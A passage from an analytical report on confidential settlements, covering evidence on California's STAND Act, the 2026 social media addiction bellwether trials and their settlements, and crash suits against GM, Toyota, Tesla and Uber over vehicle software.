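Many lawyers who represent victims also oppose these laws. Debra Katz, a prominent lawyer for harassment plaintiffs, argued that without the leverage of confidentiality, victims would be "dramatically less likely to secure settlements." Her argument is consistent with Daughety and Reinganum's models, in which the first plaintiff can charge a company for silence. Other critics predicted longer and more bitter lawsuits.

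California's STAND Act, in effect since January 1, 2019, prohibits settlement terms that hide the facts of sexual assault, sexual harassment or sex discrimination claims once somebody has filed a lawsuit or an agency complaint. The parties may still keep the amount secret, and the claimant can ask to stay anonymous. In 2022, a second law extended the ban to discrimination based on other traits, such as race and age.

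Engstrom and colleagues used records of more than 250,000 cases in the Los Angeles Superior Court to measure how the covered cases changed between 2018 and 2019. They then subtracted the change in similar cases that the act did not cover. They used two comparison groups, other discrimination cases and the remaining employment cases. The difference estimates the act's effect, provided that the covered and uncovered cases would have changed by the same amount without the act.

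| Measure | Covered cases filed in 2018 | Effect, compared with other discrimination cases | Effect, compared with other employment cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases per month | About 90 | 7 fewer | 11 fewer |
| Share lasting at least 18 months | 40% | Almost no change | 5 points higher |
| Docket entries in the first 18 months | 43.5 | 1.8 fewer | 1.9 fewer |

Only the drop of 11 cases and the 5-point rise were statistically significant, and the drop only weakly so. The results are stronger evidence against the collapse that some critics predicted than against a modest effect. The estimates for case length and docket activity are less reliable because the covered cases were already following a different trend from the others before the act took effect, though this was less clear for docket activity. The pandemic also disrupted courts during the 18-month follow-up period for many of the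 cases.

None of the three measures tracks the settlement rate directly, but cases should have lasted much longer if companies had stopped settling, and they didn't. The study had no data on payments, so the researchers interviewed 22 lawyers. Of the 15 who gave a clear answer about whether the act had reduced plaintiffs' bargaining power, only one, a defense lawyer, said yes, and estimated that it lowered settlements in perhaps 10 percent of cases. Their answers are encouraging for supporters of the act, but lawyers can't easily know what a client would have received without it.

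Some settlements may also have stayed secret in practice. In seven interviews, the researchers heard indications that parties were still signing the forbidden clauses, or trying to avoid the act by choosing another state's law. A plaintiff who doesn't know that a clause is void may obey it. The more often this happened, the weaker the Los Angeles data are as evidence about settlement without secrecy.

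The small fall in filings may have occurred partly because the act led some employers to settle earlier. The act applies only after a filing, so an employer can still buy complete silence by settling first, which leaves no court record. The study can't distinguish these cases from claims that people dropped.

Bullock and Hersch (2024), in *The Impact of Banning Confidential Settlements on Discrimination Dispute Resolution*, reported that New Mexico's ban on secret settlements increased filings and reduced settlement rates, which is closer to what the critics expected. But New Mexico is small, and the data included only 51 federal employment cases filed there in 2019, some of which probably had nothing to do with the law. A few unusual cases could have changed the result.

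Companies can also use clauses that a law does not restrict. Legal Dive reports that a study of New Jersey's 2019 ban found the only noticeable side effect was that employers' lawyers had become more likely to recommend non-disparagement agreements.

All of this evidence comes from employment disputes and may not apply to suits over dangerous products. A harassment complaint usually describes the main events, so the employer has less left to hide once it is filed. One defense lawyer told the California researchers that the main purpose of secrecy was to stop one payment from setting the price of the next, and the STAND Act lets parties keep the amount confidential. A company with a damaging safety memo has more reason to keep the facts secret, because thousands of users might sue over them. Banning secrecy about such facts could reduce what the company will pay an early plaintiff by much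 more than the STAND Act seems to have done.

The only evidence on product cases is weak. Two studies from the early 2000s found no sign that Florida's law had discouraged settlements, but both only compared injury filings before and after 1990, without checking for changes in other kinds of case or in other states. The law also can't have discouraged many settlements if people rarely invoke it.

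### Settlements that open the files

A plaintiff can also demand that a defendant publish internal documents as a condition of settlement. In May 1998, Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota settled with the major cigarette companies near the end of a long trial. The companies agreed to pay more than $6 billion and to keep a depository in Minneapolis open to the public for ten years. It held millions of pages of internal documents from the litigation. A national settlement with 46 states later that year required the companies to put documents online, and the University of California, San Francisco now maintains a searchable archive of them.

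In a 2021 settlement with North Carolina, the e-cigarette company Juul paid $40 million and similarly agreed to make internal documents public. University libraries have since put them online. Such an archive is much more useful to researchers than a set of trial exhibits because it includes the routine messages that show who knew what and when.

Both plaintiffs were states, probably not by coincidence. An attorney general can treat publication as a benefit to voters, while an injured person who insists on it may have to accept less money. But West Virginia let Purdue's documents stay sealed. Frances Hughes, then the state's chief deputy attorney general, told Reuters that it had agreed to Purdue's sealing requests to get the evidence and avoid a long fight.

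Minnesota could ask for an archive because it had spent nearly four years forcing the companies to produce the documents for it. A state that settled with a technology company in the first few months could still require publication, but it would have to specify which files the company must search and find a way to check that none were missing. Without depositions or document requests to compare against, the state would rely heavily on the company's own account of which documents it had.

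## Bellwether trials and the social media cases

A company facing thousands of similar suits can rarely settle enough of them early enough to avoid handing over internal documents. It usually produces them once, to lawyers working for all the plaintiffs. After that, settlement can only limit which documents and witnesses a jury sees. The company can still avoid bellwether trials by settling with the few plaintiffs whose cases come first. In the Los Angeles suits over social media addiction, five bellwether cases had ended by early November 2026, only one of them in a verdict.

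### From thousands of suits to one trial

First, a court gathers the suits before one judge, in a federal MDL or a California JCCP. The judge appoints a small group of plaintiffs' lawyers to lead. They write a master complaint with the plaintiffs' shared claims, and each plaintiff adds a short form describing his or her own injury.

The lead lawyers then request the company's internal documents and question its employees on behalf of all the plaintiffs. At this stage most plaintiffs do little more than fill in a questionnaire about their health and their use of the product. The company therefore hands over most of its documents before anyone has looked closely at any individual plaintiff's case.

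Lawyers next prepare each case in the pool of possible test cases, perhaps 20 out of 3,000, by collecting medical records and questioning parents, teachers and doctors. The judge decides which experts may testify and whether any claims should end without a trial. In Los Angeles, the companies asked Judge Kuhl to end the first three test cases this way. They argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment protected them and that the plaintiffs couldn't show that the apps' design had caused their problems. Bloomberg Law reported that Kuhl had already allowed ten of eleven proposed experts to testify, though not about the companies' intentions.

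The judge sets trial dates for a few of the cases that survive. Each verdict binds only the parties to that trial. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, says a test trial should establish whether the claims are likely to succeed across the whole group and how much each should be worth.

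A federal MDL judge has less freedom to choose test cases than a California JCCP judge, who can try any of the coordinated suits. In *Lexecon v. Milberg Weiss* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an MDL judge may not keep a case for trial if it came from another district. The parties can waive this limit, but a company that refuses can keep some cases off the federal judge's trial calendar.

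### Who picks the test cases

The judge can draw the pool at random, choose it personally or let each side nominate cases. The method matters because a few claims may account for most of the money. If 10 out of 100 claims are worth $5 million each, 60 are worth $500,000 each and 30 are worth nothing, the average is $800,000.

If each side picks three cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers will choose three of the $5 million claims and the company will choose three worthless ones. The six cases average $2.5 million, about three times the true average. They may also produce no trials, because the company can settle the three strong cases and the plaintiffs can drop the three weak ones.

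A random draw is fair on average, but six cases are too few. A little over half the time, the draw would include none of the $5 million claims, and the six would then average at most $500,000. The judge could draw a larger pool and let each side strike the cases it likes least, much as lawyers strike jurors. That would leave mostly $500,000 claims, which are typical but worth less than the average.

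About 3,000 people claimed in *In re Chevron U.S.A.* (1997) that pollution from an old oil storage site had harmed them. The trial judge planned to try 30 of their claims, with each side choosing 15, and to apply some of the findings to everyone. The Fifth Circuit appeals court refused to let the results bind the other claimants, because the claims picked by each side were not a representative sample. Judges can still use claims picked this way for trials that only inform negotiations.

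An unusual test case can mislead negotiators even though its outcome doesn't bind the other cases. In *The Verdict Valuation Paradox*, Hinton, McKnight and Grandi, consultants at the Brattle Group, point out that plaintiffs' lawyers have an incentive to push their highest-value cases first. Defendants may settle weak claims cheaply to set a low benchmark for later ones. The consultants also warn that the prospect of a mass settlement can change who files. About 2,000 people had sued the Boy Scouts of America over sexual abuse before its bankruptcy, and more than 80,000 filed claims once the bankruptcy was under way.

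The first social media verdict, for $6 million, shows how large the error could be. Multiplying it by the roughly 3,300 injury suits in Los Angeles gives $19.8 billion. If only half of the plaintiffs won, and the average award were $3 million because the lawyers had started with a strong case, the total would be about $5 billion. Both adjustments are guesses, and one verdict isn't enough to tell whether they are too large or too small.

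### What a company gains by settling a test case

If a verdict for the plaintiff would raise the average value of 3,000 similar claims by $50,000, avoiding that verdict would save the company $150 million, far more than most individual claims could be worth.

That figure assumes the company would certainly lose. If it has a 40 percent chance of winning, and a win would lower the average claim by $30,000, the trial would raise the average by an expected $18,000, or $54 million in total. If a win would lower it by $75,000, the expected change is zero. The expected change should be close to zero when lawyers on both sides have valued the claims accurately, because today's value already includes the chance of a bad verdict.

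A company might pay to avoid a trial because it can't afford the worst outcome, or because a trial would attract more plaintiffs. Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026) put the number of personal injury suits against the social media companies at about 2,500 in January. By August, after the first verdict, the Los Angeles proceeding alone had more than 3,300. Lawyers would have filed some of the new suits anyway, so the increase doesn't measure the verdict's effect.

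A plaintiff whose trial threatens the company with a $54 million loss can ask for a settlement larger than the claim is worth, like the first plaintiff in Daughety and Reinganum's models. The plaintiff's lawyer may have mixed feelings about accepting, because a settlement helps only one client, while a good verdict would also help the lawyer's other clients with similar claims. Emily Jeffcott, for example, represented three of the five Los Angeles test plaintiffs whose cases have ended. Under legal ethics rules, the client decides whether to settle.

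When there are several defendants, each can settle separately, and the trial continues as long as one remains. A company that settles first avoids a verdict against itself, and the jury won't hear the specific allegations against it. But the verdict against the others still affects what similar claims against that company are worth. The last defendant can stop the trial by settling, which makes its settlement worth more to any company that would rather not have a verdict.

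When a company settles a test case, it has already handed over its documents, so settling keeps back only the exhibits and testimony that the trial would have added. The plaintiffs' lead lawyers keep the company's files until the whole litigation ends because they need them for the other 3,000 suits. Another plaintiff can present the same material a few months later, so the company can keep it from a jury permanently only by settling with nearly all the plaintiffs.

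### The Los Angeles test cases

Lawyers had been fighting over the Los Angeles suits for years before the October 2025 hearing, where the plaintiffs displayed internal documents from all four defendants: Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap.

The first trial concerned K.G.M., a young woman who said using social media from an early age had worsened her depression and suicidal thoughts. Snap settled with her on January 20, 2026. TikTok reached an agreement in principle on January 27, hours before jury selection. One of her lawyers said TikTok remained a defendant in the other injury suits, according to the Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026).

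Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, went to trial. In March, the jury awarded K.G.M. $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google. Meta is appealing.

The next plaintiff, R.K.C., was a 15-year-old boy from Florida with a trial date of July 27. Novak Jones (2026), in *Google’s YouTube settles case over social media harm to children*, reported YouTube's confidential settlement on June 23. TikTok settled about a week later (Stan, 2026, *TikTok settles second addiction case*), and Snap settled on July 20. Two days later, R.K.C. dropped his claims against Meta. His lawyers said he was concerned about "enduring a grueling weeks-long trial" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US teenager drops suit against Meta in social media addiction case*). Meta said it had paid him nothing.

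Snap's settlement with R.K.C. is a little surprising. At the October hearing, Snap's lawyers had said that accounts linked to his phone number had been used for less than four minutes in total. R.K.C.'s lawyers disputed the data and said he probably had other accounts. If Snap believed its own argument, it gave up money or something else of value to end a claim it thought it had a good chance of defeating.

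Kuhl had scheduled three more test cases for October. One plaintiff, a 15-year-old girl from New Jersey known as P.M-Y., dropped her claims against Meta, Google and Snap on August 20. Claims Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial* (2026) reports that the companies said they had paid her nothing and that TikTok had already settled with all three October plaintiffs. Meta said she'd had a significant mental health condition before she used social media, and that many of the other cases were similar.

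That left S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, whose cases a single jury was to hear. *Meta and Snap face major US legal test* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that only Meta and Snap remained as defendants by the start of jury selection on October 28. CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* reports that Meta settled with K.D.B. two days later, having settled with S.J. the week before. Snap settled with both on November 2. Reuters' *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) adds that this would have been Snap's first trial in the litigation and that its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had been expected to testify.

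The table lists these outcomes along with two federal cases described below.

| Case | Company | Outcome in 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. | Snap | Settled January 20 | One week before jury selection |
| K.G.M. | TikTok | Agreed to settle January 27 | Hours before jury selection |
| K.G.M. | Meta and Google | $6 million verdict in March | Full trial |
| Kentucky school district (federal) | All four | Settled in May | Shortly before trial |
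| R.K.C. | YouTube | Settled by June 23 | Five weeks before trial |
| R.K.C. | TikTok | Settled about June 30 | Four weeks before trial |
| R.K.C. | Snap | Settled July 20 | One week before trial |
| R.K.C. | Meta | Plaintiff withdrew, announced July 22 | Five days before trial |
| P.M-Y. | TikTok | Settled by August 20 | At least six weeks before trial |
| P.M-Y. | Meta, Google and Snap | Plaintiff withdrew August 20 | At least six weeks before trial |
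| States' suit (federal) | Meta | Settled August 26 | Second week of trial |
| S.J. and K.D.B. | TikTok | Settled by August 21 | At least two months before jury selection |
| S.J. and K.D.B. | YouTube | Settled between late August and October 28 | Before jury selection |
| S.J. | Meta | Settled in the week before October 30 | Just before jury selection |
| K.D.B. | Meta | Settled October 30 | During jury selection |
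| S.J. and K.D.B. | Snap | Settled November 2 | During jury selection |

Each of the five Los Angeles plaintiffs sued all four companies, making 20 plaintiff-company pairings. Fourteen ended in settlement, four in withdrawal and two in a verdict, though the companies behaved quite differently from one another.

| Company | Settled | Plaintiff withdrew | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 5 | 0 | 0 |
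| Snap | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All 14 settlements came after the companies had produced internal documents, so none was an early settlement. They still kept the most detailed evidence about TikTok and Snap from a jury, because no jury in these five cases heard a claim against either company. Jurors in K.G.M.'s case did hear from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whom Kuhl had ordered to testify.

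Five cases can't show how often test cases reach a verdict in other litigation. They were also not independent, because the same lawyers and companies appeared repeatedly and everyone involved knew how the earlier cases had ended.

### The federal test cases

The federal MDL in Oakland includes claims by individuals, more than 1,000 school districts and dozens of states. The first test trial for the school districts was due to start in June, but in May all four companies reached confidential settlements with the plaintiff, a Kentucky district. As a result, the other districts lost the chance to see how a jury would value a claim like theirs.

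In the states' case against Meta, the judge mostly denied both sides' motions for summary judgment and scheduled an August trial with an advisory jury, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. An advisory jury gives its view of the facts, but the judge decides the case.

Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL* reports that the states proposed penalties of $1.4 trillion, 350,000 times Meta's estimate of $4 million. The judge called the states' figure unreasonable and said Meta's was "not even a slap on the hand." Shortly before the trial, an appeals court let more than 3,000 suits against Meta and other companies proceed despite their Section 230 defense, Mion (2026) reports in *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits*.

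California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, while another 25 states waited for later trials. On August 26, in the second week of a trial expected to last six weeks, Meta settled with all 29 states and with many others outside the suit. Bansal puts the maximum payment at $17.1 billion, while ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), an Associated Press article, gives $18 billion. The lower figure is over 4,000 times Meta's estimate and about 1 percent of what the states had proposed.

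The settlement cut about four weeks from the trial, probably including testimony from Zuckerberg. It also ended a separate trial in Tennessee that had begun in July. Unlike the settlements with individual test plaintiffs, it removed most of the other plaintiffs who could have presented the same claims. A few remain. Florida's attorney general refused to join because the terms weren't tough enough. New Mexico had already won a $375 million jury verdict against Meta in March, and the judge there later ordered the company to pay another $567 million.

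It is unclear whether the settlement requires Meta to publish its files, as Minnesota's tobacco settlement required of the tobacco companies. The Associated Press article describes payments and new protections for children, but no document archive. The omission is only weak evidence that the settlement has no such requirement, because a short news article could easily leave it out. The states were in a good position to demand publication, because they had already been through discovery and could have named the files they wanted.

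### Fear of exposure or fear of juries

Critics say the companies settle to hide evidence. Sarah Gardner, co-founder of the child safety group Heat Initiative, told Bansal that Snap did everything it could to avoid a trial because the public would have gained access to thousands of damaging documents. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks the companies are worried about juries. In his view, they have decent defenses, especially because it is hard to prove that a specific feature harmed a specific person. But that argument is subtle and the companies are unpopular, so they settle "even cases they might win."

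The timing counts against a simple version of Gardner's explanation. A company that mainly wanted to keep its documents secret would have tried to settle before the October 2025 hearing, when the lawyers displayed some of them. All four companies waited until at least January. But settling earlier may not have kept the documents secret, since a settlement with three plaintiffs would have left thousands of others with the same documents.

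Snap fits Gardner's explanation better than the others do. It settled with K.G.M. before any jury reached a verdict, and it had never had to defend its documents or its chief executive at a trial in this litigation. In November it was still settling to avoid a trial. But Snap could also have feared a large verdict from the beginning. In January, a Bloomberg analyst already predicted that the companies would have to pay hundreds of millions of dollars and possibly far more.

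Meta's settlements in October are harder to explain as an effort to keep documents secret. Juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico had already heard the evidence against the company, and it had spent weeks at trial in Nashville and Oakland. Another trial might have revealed some new documents, but probably fewer than the first one did. But a second loss in Los Angeles would have suggested that K.G.M.'s verdict was not a fluke.

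Fear of juries doesn't fully explain Meta's behavior either. Meta did not settle with R.K.C. in July, four months after losing to K.G.M., even though Kuhl had ordered Zuckerberg to testify again, according to Law360's *Meta's Zuckerberg Ordered Back For 2nd LA Social Media Trial*. Meta may have thought R.K.C.'s case was weak and the two autumn cases were strong, which would match how defendants settled malpractice claims in Studdert and Mello's study. In Oakland, the jury was only advisory, so Meta paid billions to avoid a judge's decision.

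The two fears also overlap, because a damaging memo is among the things most likely to turn a jury against a company. Mark Lanier, the lead lawyer for S.J. and K.D.B., said "this jury would have found the companies' conduct reprehensible," according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. The lawyers were still choosing the jury when Snap settled, so he was presumably basing this on the evidence he planned to present.

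Even if the settlement amounts were public, they wouldn't show why a company settled, because it might pay an unusually high price either to keep documents out of court or to stop a verdict from raising the value of other claims. It would be more useful to know what alternatives the company would accept. A company that mainly feared disclosure should be willing to let a private arbitrator decide the test cases under a confidentiality agreement, while one that mainly feared juries should prefer a public trial before a judge alone.

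Goldman was more cautious than either side when Snap and TikTok settled in January. He told Bloomberg that outsiders didn't know whether the companies had paid any money or agreed to change their products. The companies might have been trying to gain time or avoid a particularly sympathetic plaintiff. The later settlements show a much clearer pattern of avoiding trial, but most of those explanations are still possible because the terms are confidential.

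### Making test trials harder to avoid

Goldman told Bansal that settling a test case removes it from the sample, so the court doesn't get the information it wanted. Dickinson agrees that both sides then know less about what the remaining claims are worth. The lawyers still learn something from the negotiations, but most other plaintiffs learn very little from a confidential settlement.

A judge can respond by keeping replacement cases ready, so that when one settles, another goes to trial soon after. This makes it more expensive for the company to avoid trial. In the earlier example, a trial would cost the company an extra $54 million on average. If each test plaintiff would settle for $2 million, the company could pay 27 of them for the same amount. But later plaintiffs would see what was happening and ask for more. If the first settlement were $2 million and each one after it were 50%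 larger, the seventh would bring the total above $54 million.

The judge could also let the plaintiffs choose the replacement when a company settles a case, and let the company choose when a plaintiff withdraws one. Settling a strong case would then bring forward another strong one, and withdrawing a weak case would bring forward another weak one, so each side would be discouraged from removing the cases that are worst for it. The replacements wouldn't be a representative sample, but at least some of them would probably reach a jury.

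Preparing replacements costs money and is stressful for the plaintiffs. Each new test plaintiff has to hand over medical records and answer questions under oath, often about self-harm or an eating disorder. Both plaintiffs who withdrew in 2026 were 15. Some test cases will end because the plaintiff finds the process too stressful, however many replacements the judge has ready.

Joint trials make it harder for a company to stop a trial by paying one person. In August, a lawyer for S.J. and K.D.B., two of the Los Angeles plaintiffs, asked Kuhl to combine their trials. Meta's lawyer objected that they were "fundamentally different cases," according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. Because the two plaintiffs were to share a jury, canceling the trial took eight agreements, one between each plaintiff and each company, and the companies reached all eight.

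Twenty plaintiffs would have required 80 agreements, but Meta's objection would also have been much stronger. Jurors who hear from 20 teenagers with similar illnesses may assume that the apps caused all of them, without looking closely at each medical history. A judge could reduce that risk by asking the jury to decide first whether the design was unreasonably dangerous and whether the company knew it. Those questions depend mainly on the company's files, so jurors would see many of the internal documents before hearing about any plaintiff's health. To avoid that part of the trial, a company would have to settle with all 20 plaintiffs beforehand.

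## Suits over vehicle and aircraft software

A crash suit usually involves one collision and one or two families, so the company can often end it with a single agreement. The table lists six disputes by the stage at which they ended, earliest first.

| Dispute | Harm | Suit filed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herzberg's family and Uber | March 18, 2018 | None before the settlement | Settled by March 29, 2018 |
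| Ethiopian Airlines families and Boeing | March 10, 2019 | From 2019 | Boeing accepted liability on November 10, 2021 |
| Melton v. General Motors | March 2010 | 2011 | Settled in fall 2013, reopened, settled again on March 13, 2015 |
| Huang v. Tesla | 2018 | April 26, 2019 | Settled April 8, 2024, a day before trial |
| Bookout v. Toyota | September 2007 | 2008 | $3 million verdict on October 24, 2013, settled within hours |
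| Benavides v. Tesla | April 25, 2019 | 2021 | $243 million verdict in August 2025, now on appeal |

### Uber settles before anyone sues

A self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across the road. KTAR's *Family of woman killed in Tempe self-driving car accident settles with Uber* reports that her husband and daughter reached a settlement. *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) reports that their lawyer would not reveal the terms. The settlement came 11 days after the crash.

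Uber had no document requests to answer because there was no lawsuit. Its settlement left no court record, whereas even the month 4 settlement in the chat-app case left a public complaint. A year later, it was announced that Uber would not face criminal charges either (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death*), so no criminal trial would make its files public. The public had to rely mainly on official crash investigators for information.

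### The form General Motors did not produce

A protective order had stopped Brooke Melton's parents from warning others about General Motors' ignition switches. Krisher's *Georgia lawsuit still causing trouble for GM* describes what their lawyer, Lance Cooper, found. Sensors in their daughter's Chevrolet Cobalt showed that the ignition had slipped out of the "run" position just before the crash. GM's documents showed that its engineers had known for years that this could happen. The company had told dealers how to fix the switch, but only for customers who complained.

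An engineering expert working for Cooper then discovered that somebody had changed the parts inside the switch after GM built Melton's car, making the switch much less likely to slip. In a spring 2013 deposition, the switch's lead designer, Ray DeGiorgio, said he knew nothing about the change and had never authorized it. Cooper says GM produced no record of the change, even when the judge ordered the company to.

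GM's outside lawyer called the altered switch a "bombshell" and warned of a large verdict. An internal investigation for GM's board later found that company lawyers had failed to heed warnings about punitive damages, which are awarded beyond compensation to punish a defendant, according to Insurance Journal (2014). GM settled for $5 million. Claims Journal's *Lawyer Wants to Revive GM Ignition Switch Death Lawsuit* (2014) and the World Socialist Web Site (2014) date the agreement to September 2013, while Krisher gives October.

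The missing record came out the next year, after GM recalled the cars and congressional staff demanded documents from the company and from Delphi, which made the switch. Delphi handed over a GM form on which DeGiorgio had approved the change in April 2006. The board's investigator found the same form in GM's files, where it had been since June 2006. DeGiorgio told the investigator he didn't remember signing it.

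The Meltons asked the court to reopen their case in May 2014, arguing that GM had tricked them into settling. That August, the judge refused GM's request to dismiss the new suit, but the case still did not go to trial. Crisco (2015) reports that the family settled again the following March, this time for a confidential amount.

Discovery in this case closed only part of the gap between what the two sides knew, unlike in the models of private information. Cooper knew that the switch had changed but couldn't prove who had approved it, and he settled because he thought he could get no further. Parties can therefore settle after document production but before the most important document is disclosed.

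### Toyota's source code reaches a jury

Jean Bookout was injured and Barbara Schwarz died when a 2005 Toyota Camry accelerated out of control in Oklahoma. Their case depended on the throttle system's software, which no family could easily have afforded to examine alone. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013), software expert Michael Barr writes that lawyers for many people suing Toyota hired him in 2011, and that from January 2012 he led seven engineers in reviewing the company's source code.

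Barr and another software expert, Philip Koopman, testified at the Oklahoma trial in October 2013. Koopman's testimony is publicly available in the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013). Both experts concluded that the system was defective and had gaps in its safeguards, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). The jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard," which allowed punitive damages. Toyota settled before sunrise the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota faces the wrath of a jury* (2013), so the jury never set an amount for those damages.

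Toyota had won three earlier jury trials, but none of those plaintiffs had alleged the software defect that Barr described. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013), lawyers elsewhere were already studying his testimony for their own suits. By then, settling could only prevent a punitive award, which would also have given later plaintiffs a higher figure to bargain from.

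### Tesla before the Miami verdict

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed on a California highway while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software. Fortune (2019) reports that his family sued in April 2019. Tesla settled almost five years later, and the court filings did not disclose the amount, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). Axios' *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot crash lawsuit* (2024) describes the settlement as apparently Tesla's first in a suit over its driver-assistance software.

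Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised that the company would "never surrender/settle an unjust case against us." For a while Tesla's record fit that promise. It won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023, including the first over a death, Molander v. Tesla (Fortune, 2023).

The next major trial concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while his Model S was on Autopilot. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her estate sued in 2021 and Angulo in 2022, according to docket numbers in Tesla (2025), the company's motion to overturn the verdict.

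The plaintiffs wanted the "collision snapshot," a record of what the car's cameras had detected, but Tesla said it didn't have it. Thadani and Siddiqui describe in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* how the plaintiffs got it anyway. In 2024 their lawyers recovered the car's Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept it since the crash, and brought in a hacker known for extracting data from wrecked Teslas. He searched a copy of the computer's contents and within minutes found the key data, along with confirmation that Tesla's servers had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

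Tesla later acknowledged that it had the data on its servers all along. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that the company had withheld it intentionally, but she ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on retrieving it. At trial, Tesla's lawyer argued that the data proved McGee could have stopped if he had been watching the road, and the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it proved the car had failed to warn him.

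The trial also made public some of what Tesla had disclosed in discovery. The company had admitted knowing of eight other crashes in which an inattentive driver was using Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature. Bloom let the jury hear about these crashes, and Tesla argues in its motion that this was an error.

### The offer that failed

On May 30, 2025, the plaintiffs offered to settle for $60 million, according to Carrier Management (2025). Tesla refused. The jury later found the company 33 percent responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against it.

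Tesla's refusal to settle may have been reasonable. Leaving aside legal fees and the effect on other suits, paying $60 million to avoid a $243 million loss makes sense only if the chance of that loss is above about 25 percent. Tesla had won both of its earlier Autopilot trials.

Tesla also made an offer. According to Hawkins in *Tesla rejected $60 million settlement in Autopilot case*, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said it was a fraction of what they had asked for and required confidentiality, and that "our clients weren't interested." Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down a lot of money because they wanted the public to know what Tesla had done. The plaintiffs were willing to settle at some price, since they had proposed $60 million. But a plaintiff who values publicity will ask more for silence than one who cares only about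 money, which makes a confidential deal harder to reach.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting the company. Tesla had argued in its motion that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes. If Tesla won only on that point, the total would fall to about $170 million, still far more than the plaintiffs had offered to accept.

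### Tesla after the verdict

Six weeks after the verdict, Tesla reached confidential settlements in two suits over deaths in California in 2019, according to Carrier Management (2025). One was over the death of Jovani Maldonado, 15, whose father's car was hit by a Model 3 on Autopilot. His family had sued in February 2021, and Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025) reports that the case was close to trial.

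In June 2026 news broke that Tesla had settled with the family of Johna Story, a 71-year-old pedestrian. A Model Y using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, had killed her in Arizona in November 2023. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) says her death prompted a federal defect investigation. By June 2026 Tesla had settled six known driver-assistance suits since the verdict, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*.

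Later in 2026 Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in February 2023 when his Model S hit a parked fire truck. The trial was less than two months away, according to Carscoops. The judge had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and let the family pursue a claim that Tesla had misrepresented the system.

Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* argues that Tesla pays to keep evidence away from juries, and that it lost badly the one time it didn't settle. The article leaves out Tesla's two wins in 2023. The verdict in that loss also can't explain all the settlements, because Tesla had already settled at least four driver-assistance suits by then. One was over the death of Jeremy Banner, whose Model 3 hit a tractor-trailer in Florida in 2019. A state appeals court had already barred his family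 from seeking punitive damages. Tesla still settled, days before the start of the Miami trial that led to the verdict, as Sri reports in *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit*.

Still, the pace seems to have increased. If Huang's was the first, Tesla settled at least four suits in the 16 months before the verdict and six in the 11 months after it. The verdict is a plausible reason, since it raised what other plaintiffs could expect to win, but more suits may have been nearing trial. Tesla also settled suits about other features. In April 2026, hours before trial, it settled a Florida suit over a disabled speed limiter, according to EVXL's *Tesla Settles Florida Teen Wrongful Death Case Hours Before Trial* (2026).

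Few of these look like early settlements. The families of Huang, Banner and Maldonado had each been suing for more than four years when they settled, long enough for their lawyers to obtain many documents.

### Boeing admits fault

Boeing limited discovery in the lawsuits over a 737 MAX crash without first settling with each victim's family. The plane crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its flight-control software had repeatedly forced the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor, as had happened in a crash off Indonesia five months earlier.

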